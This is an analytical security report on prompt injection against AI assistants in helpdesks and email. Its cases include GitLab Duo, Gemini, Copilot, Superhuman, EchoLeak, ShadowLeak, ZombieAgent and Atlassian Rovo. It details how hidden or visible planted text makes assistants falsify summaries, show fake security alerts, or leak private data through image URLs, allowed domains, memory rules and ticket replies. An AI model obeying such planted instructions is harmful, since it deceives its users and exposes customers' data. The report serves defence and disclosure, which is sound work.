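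About a minute later, the issue appeared in the project and looked normal. When the person playing the victim asked GitLab's chat to summarise it, the chat replied that they first had to accept some terms and linked to a page the attacker had chosen. In another test, joaxcar hid text in a comment, and the "View Summary" button produced his specified output "almost every time". That is his estimate, and he gave no count to support it.

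The sanitisation worked as intended in both tests. It kept potentially dangerous markup out of the browser, which also hid the only sign of the attack from the employee.

GitLab released a fix on September 25, 2024, more than five months after the report. The flaw affected the Enterprise Edition from version 16.0 onwards. In its notice, GitLab confirmed that an AI feature read unsanitised content, but didn't explain what it had changed. It also didn't mention that the text could come in by email, so an administrator reading the notice would have had little reason to connect the flaw with the support address. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-4099* (2024), an assessment two days after the release recorded no known exploitation.

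### Why the severity scores differ

GitLab scored the flaw at 3.1 out of 10 (low). Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-4099* (2024) lists it at 5.3 (medium) and cites the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). CERT.hr's *CVE-2024-4099* (2024) and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-4099* (2024), from the Croatian and Spanish national security centres, also list 5.3.

Both scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates them from the answers to standard questions. GitLab and the NVD agree that the attacker works over the network, needs no privileges, can't read secret data and can do limited damage to data integrity. But GitLab considers the attack complex and says it needs some action by a user, while the NVD considers it simple and says it needs none.

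GitLab's rating for user interaction is better supported, because the victim in joaxcar's demonstration had to ask for a summary. The NVD's rating for attack complexity fits his report better, because he found the summary feature particularly easy to take over. Combining those two ratings gives a CVSS score of 4.3.

joaxcar himself proposed no number, but he rated the damage to integrity as high, on the ground that the attack made the AI features completely unreliable. He conceded that "low" might be right for GitLab as a whole. That single change would raise GitLab's score to 5.3 and the NVD's to 7.5. CVSS asks how much damage a flaw does to a system's information, and here the stored information stayed intact while the account that staff received of it was false. The answer about user action also depends on the trigger. If GitLab had run the same summary automatically on every new ticket,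 the attack would have needed no user at all.

### Other hiding places

Attackers have several other ways to put text where a model will read it and a person won't. The phishing emails in Mascellino's report carried hidden instructions, so criminals are already doing this.

An attacker can style text so that its size or colour makes it impossible to see, though it remains on the page. Heinzelmann and Port used this technique in Shortwave to hide an instruction that made the assistant vouch for a phishing email. TechRepublic's *GitLab Vulnerability ‘Highlights the Double-Edged Nature of AI Assistants’* describes white text inside mathematical formulas, which GitLab's assistant read and users couldn't see. A filter that removes only dangerous code may leave such text in place, because colouring text is normally harmless.

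HTML comments are notes that programmers leave in the source of a page. Browsers never display them, so they need no special styling to stay hidden, but they remain in the raw email.

Encoded text is different because people can see it. Schemes such as Base64 and Base16 turn a sentence into letters and digits that look like machine output, and some models can decode it. Support staff may pay it little attention in a ticket, since customers often paste in error logs full of similar strings.

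Invisible characters, such as the zero-width characters that control how letters join in some writing systems, are part of a message's text rather than its formatting. They can therefore survive when an employee copies the message from the helpdesk into another system.

Attachments can conceal text in any of these ways, and the employee has to open a separate file to have any chance of noticing.

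GitLab's experience suggests that closing one of these gaps doesn't close the others. In June 2025, nine months after the fix for CVE-2024-4099, *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025) reported that earlier comments on a proposed code change could steer the assistant's review of it. *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* (Underhill, 2025) covered another round of patches that November. Each AI feature may fetch its text by a different route, so developers have to check each one separately.

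### Instructions in plain sight

joaxcar ended his report with a rule for GitLab: the AI should summarise the information that the user is presented with. He accepted that removing prompt injection completely would be hard, but wanted any attack to be visible on the screen. Developers can enforce much of this by removing hidden text before the model reads it. An employee would then at least be able to find the paragraph that caused a strange answer.

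The rule helps only when a person reads the ticket. With retrieval, triage on arrival or a nightly agent, a person may well never open it, and then hiding the instruction makes no difference.

Injected instructions can also work in visible text. After several known techniques failed on Shortwave, Heinzelmann and Port sent an email with a plain sentence in brackets, asking any AI that summarised the email to include a particular word. The assistant did so. A person reading that email would probably have noticed the odd sentence, but an attacker can write an email that looks ordinary throughout. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), researchers told a model to write casual business emails of 60 to 100 words that would lead an email assistant to send a reply its user hadn't authorised. One suggested scenario was a supplier checking that a subscription should renew for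 another year. An email like that doesn't have to mention AI or hide anything, so an employee who read it all would see an ordinary question from a supplier.

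## How a planted instruction falsifies a summary or chat answer

Even if an assistant has no tools and no way to send data out, a stranger can do damage just by planting text that changes its answers, because employees act on those answers.

Researchers have shown several ways a planted instruction can falsify a summary or chat answer. joaxcar's email made GitLab's chat show an employee a request to accept some terms, and Heinzelmann and Port got Shortwave to present a phishing email as trustworthy. According to Mascellino, Barracuda described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task. Other planted texts make the assistant report a false security alert, change a date or omit true information.

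Anyone who sends an email can already lie in it. Having the assistant repeat the lie helps an attacker most when the lie seems to come from somebody else, such as the company that makes the assistant, or when it is about records the attacker didn't write.

### False security alerts in Gemini and Copilot

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack on the email summaries that Google's Gemini assistant writes in Gmail. An outside researcher reported the attack to 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. The email contained ordinary visible text and no links or attachments, but hidden text told Gemini to end its summary with a warning.

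The recipient opened the email and clicked "Summarize this email". The summary ended with an alert about a compromised Gmail password, which included a phone number to call. The visible message did not mention a password, and the alert looked as though Google had written it.

The recipient still has to call the number and give something away. 0din rated the risk as moderate for this reason, although an attacker could send the email as bulk spam. A journalist repeated the test for Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* and found that the false alert could also include links to active phishing sites.

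Google told SecurityWeek that it had seen no evidence of attackers using this specific method and that it was constantly strengthening its defences. A month before the demonstration, Google (2025) had described one defence, in which Gemini withholds the summary and shows a yellow banner when it detects suspicious content in a file. Figueroa acknowledged that Google had published mitigations after similar attacks in 2024, but wrote that the technique still worked, without reporting how often.

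*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (March 2026), from the security company Permiso, describes similar tests of Microsoft Copilot. Researchers ended an email with text addressed to Copilot, then asked for a summary in three places. Copilot refused their first, crude attempt. After they revised the email, the results depended on where they asked.

| Where the user asked | What usually happened | Exceptions |
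|---|---|---|
| "Summarize" button in Outlook | A normal summary without the planted text | Fragments of the planted text sometimes appeared |
| Copilot chat pane in Outlook | Copilot ignored the planted text or refused to follow it | It complied in some email clients |
| Copilot in Teams | A normal summary, followed by the attacker's text | None described |

In the final demonstration, the attacker's text was an alert about a sign-in from an unrecognised device, with a link to "secure" the account. Permiso gave no trial counts, so the ranking of the three places is only an impression. The differences could still matter. Permiso expects people to think of Copilot as one product and to use whichever version gives them an answer. If so, a user who gets a refusal in Outlook may switch to Teams.

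Permiso reported the problem on January 23, 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft traced part of it to how some email clients displayed content and handled links. It finished releasing fixes on March 11 and published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 the next day. Safer links would make a false alert less dangerous, but Permiso doesn't say whether Copilot has also become better at ignoring the planted text. In July, Microsoft added a separate filter for incoming email (Microsoft, *MC1422060*, 2026).

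The severity score for this flaw mostly reflects data theft rather than the false alert. Permiso had also got Copilot to put recent Teams messages into the attacker's link. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) lists the flaw at 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low one on integrity. If the confidentiality impact were zero and nothing else changed, the CVSS formula would give 4.3. An organisation that patches by score would therefore give low priority to a flaw that only falsifies summaries, even if its staff rely on those summaries to make payments.

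### Changed figures and missing facts

The Gemini and Copilot attacks added an alert to an otherwise accurate summary. In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint tested whether planted text could replace the facts in a summary. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes an Outlook add-in he built that joined an email's headers and body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with a short instruction to summarise it.

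Gibney sent a business email in two versions that looked almost identical on screen. One had 472 characters of hidden text, nearly half of what the model received. The hidden text contained a different date, an invoice amount more than five times the real one, and an instruction not to mention the discrepancy. He decided in advance what to look for and ran each version ten times.

| Content of the summary | Ordinary email | Email with hidden text |
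|---|---|---|
| False invoice amount (€46,200) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time (September 3, 14:00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of a person in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| True deadline (August 21) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

None of the false summaries contained any hint of a contradiction. They also tended to arrive slightly sooner than the accurate ones, probably because they were shorter, so a delay wouldn't have alerted the user either.

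Gibney's ten successes in ten runs are weaker evidence than they look because he set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, to zero. The ten runs were therefore close to one run repeated ten times. He used one email and one model, and left out every recommended protection, which he calls the most vulnerable way to build such a system. ReversingLabs nevertheless reports him as saying that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions, which a test on a purpose-built add-in can't show. He hadn't attacked a vendor's product, so there was no vendor response to report.

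The August test also both hid the text and gave the model an order, so it couldn't show whether either was enough alone. Forcepoint separated the two in a second test, published on September 28 and covered in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026). There, the false information looked like a later message in the same email thread. It changed an unpaid invoice from €8,650 to €46,200 and moved a supplier review from August 24 to September 3.

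Forcepoint placed this text in plain view, below 30 blank lines, or out of sight, each with and without an order to the model. According to 三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, a report on a Japanese security news site, the false amount and date appeared in all 60 summaries, ten for each of the six emails, even when the text was fully visible and there was no order. When there was an order, all four of the true facts that Forcepoint checked for disappeared. Like the first test, the second used a temperature of zero, no protections and only one email client.

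It is debatable whether the fully visible version without an order counts as prompt injection. The summariser treated the newest message in the thread as current, much as a hurried person might. Fraudsters used this kind of forged email long before language models. A careful summary would have mentioned that the thread contained two different amounts for the invoice. The email is still a problem for anyone who relies on a filter, because it contains no hidden text and no sentence that reads like a command.

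### Whether the assistant makes a message more believable

Permiso argues that users trust a Copilot summary more than the email behind it. Its researcher Andi Ahmeti was struck more by "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's interface than by Copilot following the planted text (quoted in Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*).

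Ahmeti doesn't say who found it more convincing. Permiso, Figueroa and Gibney didn't test this on users or cite a study that did, so the claim rests on the researchers' judgement. Greshake and colleagues only suspected something similar about Bing Chat in 2023. Wang and colleagues measured persuasion by an agent, but they used models in place of people.

The judgement is plausible because companies train their staff to be suspicious of emails, and few of the usual warning signs survive in a summary. The summary may omit the sender's odd address, and the assistant writes in its usual style even if the attacker's English is poor. The user also asked for the summary, whereas a phishing email arrives uninvited.

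But the effect may not be large. Permiso itself says that people have ignored frightening warnings in emails for decades, and they may ignore them in summaries too. A password alert is out of place at the end of a summary about a supplier meeting, and some users will know from experience that assistants make mistakes. Researchers could settle much of this by showing the same alert to some employees in an email and to others in a summary, then comparing how many click.

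A false security alert depends on the reader believing that Google or Microsoft wrote it, but a changed invoice amount only requires the reader to believe that the summary matches the email.

### A false summary at the support desk

Suppose the invoicing company has its assistant write a short summary of every new ticket. Another program uses the summary to set the ticket's priority and choose a team, and staff may approve refunds of up to €200 on their own. The stranger's visible complaint is still about a failing export. This time, the stranger uses a hidden paragraph to ask the assistant to report that the customer has lost a week of invoices and that a colleague has already promised a refund of €180.

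The program marks the ticket as urgent and sends it to the billing team. An employee there reads the summary, sees what looks like a colleague's promise and approves the payment. The model has only written text, and no private data has left the company.

If the stranger had openly claimed that somebody promised a refund, the employee would probably have checked. In the summary, the claim can look like a fact from the company's own records. Each ticket that wrongly goes to the front of the queue also makes other customers wait longer, and someone who sent hundreds of such tickets could delay the response to a real fault.

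This example is invented, but it resembles a résumé that Barracuda found, in which hidden text told an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. A recruiter who reads only the highest-rated applications would be relying on a score that one applicant had tried to set. Mascellino doesn't report whether the tool followed the instruction.

The false summary may also outlast the employee's decision. Kumar points out in *PromptSpy* that AI systems now often process text generated by other AI systems. If the helpdesk saves the summary as an internal note, a later assistant may read about the promised refund and repeat the promise. Deleting the stranger's hidden paragraph wouldn't help then, because the company's own software has already restated the claim in a note under its own name.

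### Opening the original message

Gibney recommends checking a model's output against the source, and a company could reasonably tell its staff to open the ticket before acting. This works better against some falsehoods than others.

Comparing the summary or answer with the original message works fairly well for catching a changed figure, even when the planted text is hidden. In the August test, the visible email still contained the real invoice amount, so anyone who made the comparison would have noticed the difference. They wouldn't have found the cause, but they would have had a good reason not to pay. The employee at the invoicing company could likewise have seen that the complaint didn't mention a refund.

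A false security alert is harder to check by opening the email. The user won't find the alert there, but because it isn't presented as part of the email, its absence may even seem to confirm that Google or Microsoft added it. Opening the fully visible version of the forged thread from the September test may not help either. The reader would see the true amount first and then the false one in what looks like a later message, and could easily mistake the false amount for a correction.

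Checking also takes up the time the summary was supposed to save. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, asked IT Brew (2025) what would happen if an attacker put a visible command in a 20-page email. Few people would read far enough to find it after receiving a summary. Checking short messages takes time too. An employee who spends two minutes checking each of 80 tickets would need 2 hours and 40 minutes a day. John Bambenek, a security consultant quoted by ReversingLabs, expects many users to act on the summary alone.

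Missing information is even harder to catch. If an employee asks for this week's complaints about exports and a planted instruction makes the assistant leave one out, she can open every ticket in the answer and find nothing wrong. None of these demonstrations tried to suppress another person's message, so it's unclear how easily an attacker could do it.

A company could limit the work by requiring staff to open the original only for important decisions, such as refunds and changes to bank details. This is sensible when an employee is about to make the decision herself. It doesn't help when staff have already used the summary to judge which tickets are important, because a serious complaint summarized as a minor question may never reach anyone who would check it.

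## How private data leaves through the assistant's answers

Displaying an assistant's answer can send private data to an attacker, even if the assistant has no tool for sending messages. An instruction planted in an email or support ticket gets the model to write a web address that contains private text from its prompt. Any program that requests the address sends that text to the attacker's server.

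### How a web address carries data

Suppose an attacker owns the invented domain pictures.example, and the model writes this address in an answer:

`pictures.example/logo.png?note=blue-umbrella`

The part before the slash identifies a server, the next part names a file, and the part after the question mark passes extra information to the server. A shop's website puts search terms in its addresses in much the same way. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. The owner of pictures.example can therefore read "blue-umbrella" in the log, even if there is no file called logo.png. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the request only on its way to the server. In an attack, a customer's phone number or a passage from an email would replace "blue-umbrella".

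The data leaves only when a program requests the address. This happens if the user clicks a link to it, if the answer includes an image with that address, or if the assistant opens the page itself. Many chat interfaces make the first two easy because they turn Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into working links and images. A Markdown link can have any label, so the user may not see where it leads. The browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer, without a click, and the image can be as small as one pixel.

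At the invoicing company, an employee might ask about failing exports and get an accurate answer with an invisible image at the end. The address of that image could contain details from another customer's ticket. Taking away the assistant's permission to send email wouldn't prevent this. (An agent that can answer tickets can also put the data in its reply, which Willison (2025) recommends allowing only after a person has confirmed it.)

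### GitLab Duo Chat: a link that needed a click

joaxcar (2024), in *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat*, reported an attack of this type on GitLab's AI chat on March 15, 2024, a month before his report on hidden text in Service Desk emails. He posted a comment containing planted text on a public issue. When the victim asked Duo Chat about the issue, the answer included a link with a harmless label, and clicking it sent private data to a website of the attacker's choice.

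In one test, the data was an access token from an internal comment that outsiders couldn't see. In another, it was the description of a private issue in a project the attacker couldn't open. Duo Chat could fetch that issue because the victim had access to it. The victim had to ask two questions before the link appeared.

joaxcar estimated that the planted text worked about one time in three. He gave no count, and the victim still had to click the link, so the share of questions that led to a leak would have been lower.

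Duo Chat did not restrict which websites it could link to. joaxcar proposed that GitLab stop displaying clickable links, allow only links to listed domains, or warn users before they leave the site. All three take effect after the model has written its answer, so they don't depend on the model ignoring the planted text.

This flaw is CVE-2024-3303. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3303 (GCVE-0-2024-3303)* (2025), a copy of the public record, lists the same HackerOne report number as joaxcar's issue, and GitLab credits him in its notice of the fix. GitLab rated the severity 6.4 out of 10. The NVD rates it 5.7, partly because it found no damage to data integrity. It is unclear from GitLab's notice whether the company adopted any of the three limits. In November 2025, GitLab patched another prompt injection flaw that exposed private issues, this time in Duo's code review. According to Underhill, it affected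 versions 17.9 and later, which all came after the first fix.

The attacker in the March report needed an account to post the comment. In April, joaxcar showed that a Service Desk email could also control the chat's answers, so an outsider without an account might have been able to steal data the same way.

A link in the assistant's answer may leak data without a click if the assistant posts in a messaging app, such as when a company connects its support assistant to a Slack channel. The security company PromptArmor points out that Telegram and Slack show previews of links in messages, and that creating a preview sends the same kind of request as a click.

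### Superhuman: an image from an allowed domain

Superhuman is an email program with a built-in assistant. In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published in January 2026, the user asks for a summary of recent mail. The assistant retrieves the emails from the last hour, including an unopened one with planted text, and writes an image address that includes the contents of the other emails. The user's browser then requests the image, which sends those contents out as part of the address.

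PromptArmor's researchers obtained the full contents of several sensitive emails through a single answer. In another test, one answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The test mailbox included financial, legal and medical messages. The researchers hid the planted text but note that hiding it wasn't necessary.

Superhuman did have a relevant control, a content security policy (CSP), which is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser. These rules include a list of the domains from which the page may load images. Superhuman's list included docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read what people submit. When the browser requested the "image", it submitted the stolen text to the attacker's form. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identified this permitted domain as the root cause.

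PromptArmor also found that planted text could leak data without images, by making Superhuman's assistant open a web address containing private email content. The assistant could open web pages to answer questions about current events, and its web tool would open any address, so the attacker didn't need a permitted domain. In Superhuman Go, a related product that reads web pages and connects to services such as Gmail and Jira, planted text on a review site led the assistant to leak financial figures from an email.

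### EchoLeak: three controls and one email

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, exposed the emails and files that a user could read. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025, and Microsoft published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

The attacker's email first has to get into the prompt. Willison (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Aim filled its email with passages on several subjects employees were likely to ask about, such as the rules for taking leave. Once Copilot retrieved the email, it received planted instructions to find the most sensitive information in the prompt and put it in a web address. The instructions also included not mentioning the email, so the employee wouldn't see it among the sources.

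Microsoft had three controls that could have stopped this, and Aim got past all of them. A classifier for planted instructions let the email through. Copilot normally removed external links and images from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The attack would then have worked if the employee clicked a link. The CSP still blocked images from unknown domains, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams domain with a service that forwarded requests to other addresses. The browser sent its request to that service, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

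Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the NVD scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores are calculated for an attack that needs no user interaction. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email, but that is a small obstacle because people use the assistant all day.

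EchoLeak was probably not the first known case in which prompt injection was used to steal data from a production AI system, although Reddy and Gujral describe it that way. Willison wrote at the time that he had already seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products, and the author of the security blog Embrace The Red says he reported a zero-click version in ChatGPT in early 2023. Like these earlier cases, EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, but it stands out for the number of controls it defeated in a widely used office product.

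### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's servers

In the attacks on GitLab, Superhuman's image display and Copilot, the request began in the user's browser. ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware found in ChatGPT in June 2025, didn't involve the browser. It attacked Deep Research, an agent that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users could connect the agent to Gmail and let it browse the web.

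In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the mailbox contains a real email from HR and an attacker's email that looks like a follow-up about a company restructuring. The user asks the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. The agent reads both emails and opens a URL that contains the employee's name and home address. OpenAI's servers send the request before the user sees any result.

A browser's CSP, a company's web gateway and the monitoring software on the company's computers have no effect on such a request. Radware found no limit on which sites the agent could contact. The remaining control was the agent's own caution. It refused Radware's first attempts, and in later ones it searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware revised the email until the agent complied.

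Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of the final version of its email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email with the same text and reports that it worked 50% of the time with practically the same user request. Neither company says how many trials it ran. Radware had several versions of the email, and OpenAI may have tested a different one or a different version of the agent. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who emailed ten of the agent's users could expect to get data from about five of them if each made a suitable request.

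### ZombieAgent: a rule stored in memory

OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to modify web addresses, so it could no longer add private text to an address from an email. In September 2025, Radware found a way to get data out through unaltered addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes attacks on data in connected services, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, and on the user's chat history and saved memories. One attack needed only an email and a later request that made ChatGPT read the inbox.

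The attack could also continue in new conversations through ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default and lets ChatGPT save notes about the user and read them later. OpenAI had anticipated some of the danger, so a chat that had used a connected service couldn't then use memory, and ChatGPT couldn't open an attacker's address stored in memory. But a chat could still read memory first and use a connected service afterwards.

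The attacker had to get the user to share a file with ChatGPT once. Text planted in the file caused ChatGPT to save two rules to its memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to find the attacker's email by its subject line and follow the instructions in it. It was also to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT read its memory, fetched the email and leaked the data before answering the user. The ban on opening addresses from memory didn't apply because the address stayed in the email.

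The rules were now saved in the user's memories, so closing the chat didn't remove them, and deleting the file presumably wouldn't either. An attacker might have been able to change the instructions by sending another email with the same subject, though Radware doesn't report testing this. Radware did show that planted text could falsify a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without any data leaving.

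Radware also described a way for the attack to spread. ChatGPT sent recent email addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which then sent the same message to each address. The worm that Greshake and colleagues tested in 2023 needed an assistant that could send email, but this attack did not.

### Repairs and evidence of misuse

| Case | Reported to the company | Repaired | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
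| GitLab Duo Chat | March 15, 2024 | February 12, 2025 | None recorded by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | None known to Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 | None mentioned by Radware |
| ZombieAgent | September 26, 2025 | December 16, 2025 | None mentioned by Radware |
| Superhuman | December 5, 2025 | December 9, 2025, with more patches until January 11, 2026 | None mentioned by PromptArmor |

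Superhuman received a report on a Friday night and switched off the vulnerable features the following Monday. GitLab took almost 11 months to release an update, which companies that run GitLab on their own servers then had to install themselves. Microsoft's fix for Copilot required no action by customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

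The last column is weaker evidence than it may look. Microsoft runs Copilot and can examine its own records, so its statement carries some weight. A researcher who finds a flaw usually can't see whether anyone else has used it, and customers may not be able to tell either. PromptArmor could find the leaked text in the browser's network log, but in ShadowLeak the request never passed through the customer's network.

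### Removing images and links

A company can block most of the image attacks by not displaying external images in answers. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023, using a Content Security Policy (CSP), according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. A support desk would lose little, since staff can open the ticket to see a customer's screenshot.

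EchoLeak shows that a filter that removes links and images from the model's text is a weak defence, because it has to recognise every way of writing them. It is safer to prevent the program that displays the answer from loading external images, however they are written.

Removing links is more disruptive because employees may want to follow them to help articles or related tickets. joaxcar's warning page is a compromise, but it leaves the decision to an employee who has just asked for the information and expects a useful link. Showing the full address as plain text would at least let the employee see a long string of unexpected data, though attackers can encode that data to look like an ordinary tracking code.

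A product may also display the same answer in several places. In a demonstration by PromptArmor, an application built on OpenAI's technology blocked a harmful image before the user saw it, but the answer could also appear on the developer's log page, which the application's filter did not control.

### Lists of allowed domains

A content security policy (CSP) or link filter with a list of allowed domains lets the assistant keep some images and links. This prevents leaks only if no outsider can receive data through any domain on the list. Superhuman's list failed because it allowed Google Forms, which an outsider can use to collect data. Microsoft's failed because it allowed a Teams service that forwarded requests to outside servers.

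Google had made a similar mistake in 2023 with its chatbot Bard. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* describes a CSP that allowed images only from Google's own domains, but one of those domains let anyone run a small program that collected data. In 2026, PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* reported another attack using an image and a Google Form, this time on OpenAI's Codex with a connected mailbox. Developers tend to allow domains owned by reputable companies, but large companies run services where strangers can store and receive data.

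PromptArmor advised the makers of Notion, a note-taking and email product, to use a strict content security policy (CSP) and check that the server delivering images couldn't forward requests elsewhere. This covers part of the problem, but a helpdesk could go further and allow images from only one server, with files that nobody outside the company can add or change.

Even a perfect CSP list controls only what the browser loads into the page. It generally doesn't stop a user from following a link, and it has no effect on an agent that opens pages from the provider's servers. A separate list could restrict that agent, but OpenAI argues that such lists are too rigid for general browsing because users visit many unusual sites, and that frequent warnings teach users to click through without reading.

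### OpenAI's check on exact addresses

OpenAI now checks the whole web address, not just its domain. A crawler, a program that collects public web pages, records addresses without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may open an address automatically if the crawler has already seen that exact address. An address that contains a user's private email is unlikely to have been on the public web. If the crawler hasn't seen an address, ChatGPT must try another site, or the user must see a warning and approve the request.

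This method also limits which links an agent can open from emails. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI responded to ZombieAgent by blocking links from emails unless they were publicly known. That report is a news aggregator's summary, and TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* says Radware didn't explain the fix. The reported restriction is consistent with the check that OpenAI described in January 2026.

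The check makes large thefts much harder but can't stop every leak. If an agent opens one of two public pages depending on what it has read, anyone who can read the server's log can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice among n pages reveals at most log₂ n bits, so with 1,024 pages each request could reveal 10 bits. At that rate, an email of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 1,600 requests, and a four-digit code would take two. Embrace The Red regards the check as a significant improvement, and suggests also preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session.

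The same post warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or fail to use it. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, but the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone lacked it for a time. The Codex finding may be another example of uneven coverage.

The check would also sometimes be inconvenient for a support desk. Customers often send links to private screenshots or shared files, which no public crawler should have seen. An agent following this rule would have to skip these links or ask an employee to approve each one, and the employee would need to recognise a suspicious address.

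### Atlassian Rovo: web search off, page requests on

An administrator who tries to turn off an assistant's web access may not prevent these problems. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, describes an example in Rovo, Atlassian's AI agent for products including Jira and Confluence, where companies keep tickets and internal documents. Rovo's setting for disabling web search across a whole organisation removed the search function but left the tool that opens search results. That tool would open any address, including one Rovo had written itself.

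In PromptArmor's test, a user uploaded a file containing hidden text and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Without asking for approval, Rovo opened a web address that contained text from tickets and Confluence documents. It also suggested the ticket updates the user wanted, and someone who reopened the chat later would see no sign of the attack. PromptArmor says support tickets from outside could also deliver such text. Rovo also displayed Markdown images, which gave attackers another way to get data out.

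PromptArmor reported the flaw on May 23, 2026. Atlassian thanked the company and opened a case, but PromptArmor says it heard nothing more for over two months and that Rovo was still vulnerable when it published. Meanwhile, Atlassian fixed a different flaw in Rovo, which required one click and also sent data out in an image address. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Atlassian fixed it on July 8 and that the finder received $6,000. The demonstration had stolen a private access key from Confluence.

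Neither flaw had a CVE number as of August 8, according to The Hacker News, so an administrator who relied on vulnerability databases wouldn't have learned about them. One who had turned off web search had good reason to think Rovo couldn't contact outside websites. A safer test is to ask the assistant to open an address on a server the company controls, then check that server's log for a request. The administrator should repeat the test with an image, because the web search setting may not affect images.

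## How an agent with tools acts on a ticket

When a company's assistant has tools to query databases, change records and send messages, a planted instruction can make it do these things directly. The attacker no longer depends on a browser loading an image or an employee clicking a link.

At the invoicing company, an agent could carry out the stranger's request for another customer's details with three tool calls: one to read the ticket, one to query the customer database, and one to send the result in a reply. Because the model receives each result before it chooses the next call, the stranger can ask for a sequence of steps without knowing what any of them will return.

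The agent makes these calls with the employee's permissions or those of a service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. A service account may have access to more data than any one support employee, because it has to serve all of them.

### Replies as a way to send data out

The helpdesk emails the company's public comments on a ticket to the stranger who opened it, so an agent that can write those comments already has the ability to communicate externally, which completes Willison's lethal trifecta.

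Blocking images, listing allowed domains and checking web addresses don't stop an agent from leaking data in a ticket reply, because the agent doesn't request a web address. The helpdesk sends the data from the company's own mail server to the person who opened the ticket, as it does with every answer. The reply can also hold a whole customer record, while OpenAI's check on exact addresses limits an attacker who uses web requests to a few bits at a time.

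This route has one disadvantage for the attacker, which is that the reply normally stays in the ticket. Anyone who opens the ticket later can read exactly what left the company, whereas a reopened chat in Atlassian's Rovo showed no trace of the theft. But staff may not open the ticket, since a company that lets an agent answer tickets is trying to reduce how many its staff have to read.

### Two demonstrations that wrote data into the ticket

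In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks demonstrated such an attack on Jira Service Management. Atlassian had launched its MCP server the month before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. The server lets AI tools summarise and classify tickets and write replies.

*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes an outsider who submits a helpdesk ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer then processes the ticket with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The agent follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions. It fetches internal data and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it without ever connecting to the MCP server.

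Waizel and colleagues don't mention whether the engineer had to approve any of these calls, or how Atlassian responded. Approval matters because a request to confirm the comment would have given the engineer a chance to notice the internal data in it. The researchers also found many companies' support portals with a web search, but the search doesn't show how many of those companies process tickets with an agent.

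They also outlined a longer attack but didn't test it. An attacker takes over the email account of a company's business partner and submits a feature request containing planted text. When a product manager answers it with an AI tool, the text makes the agent comment on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake internal page. The next day an engineer clicks the link and the page installs malware. Employees who would distrust an outside link might well follow this one, because it would presumably appear under the product manager's name.

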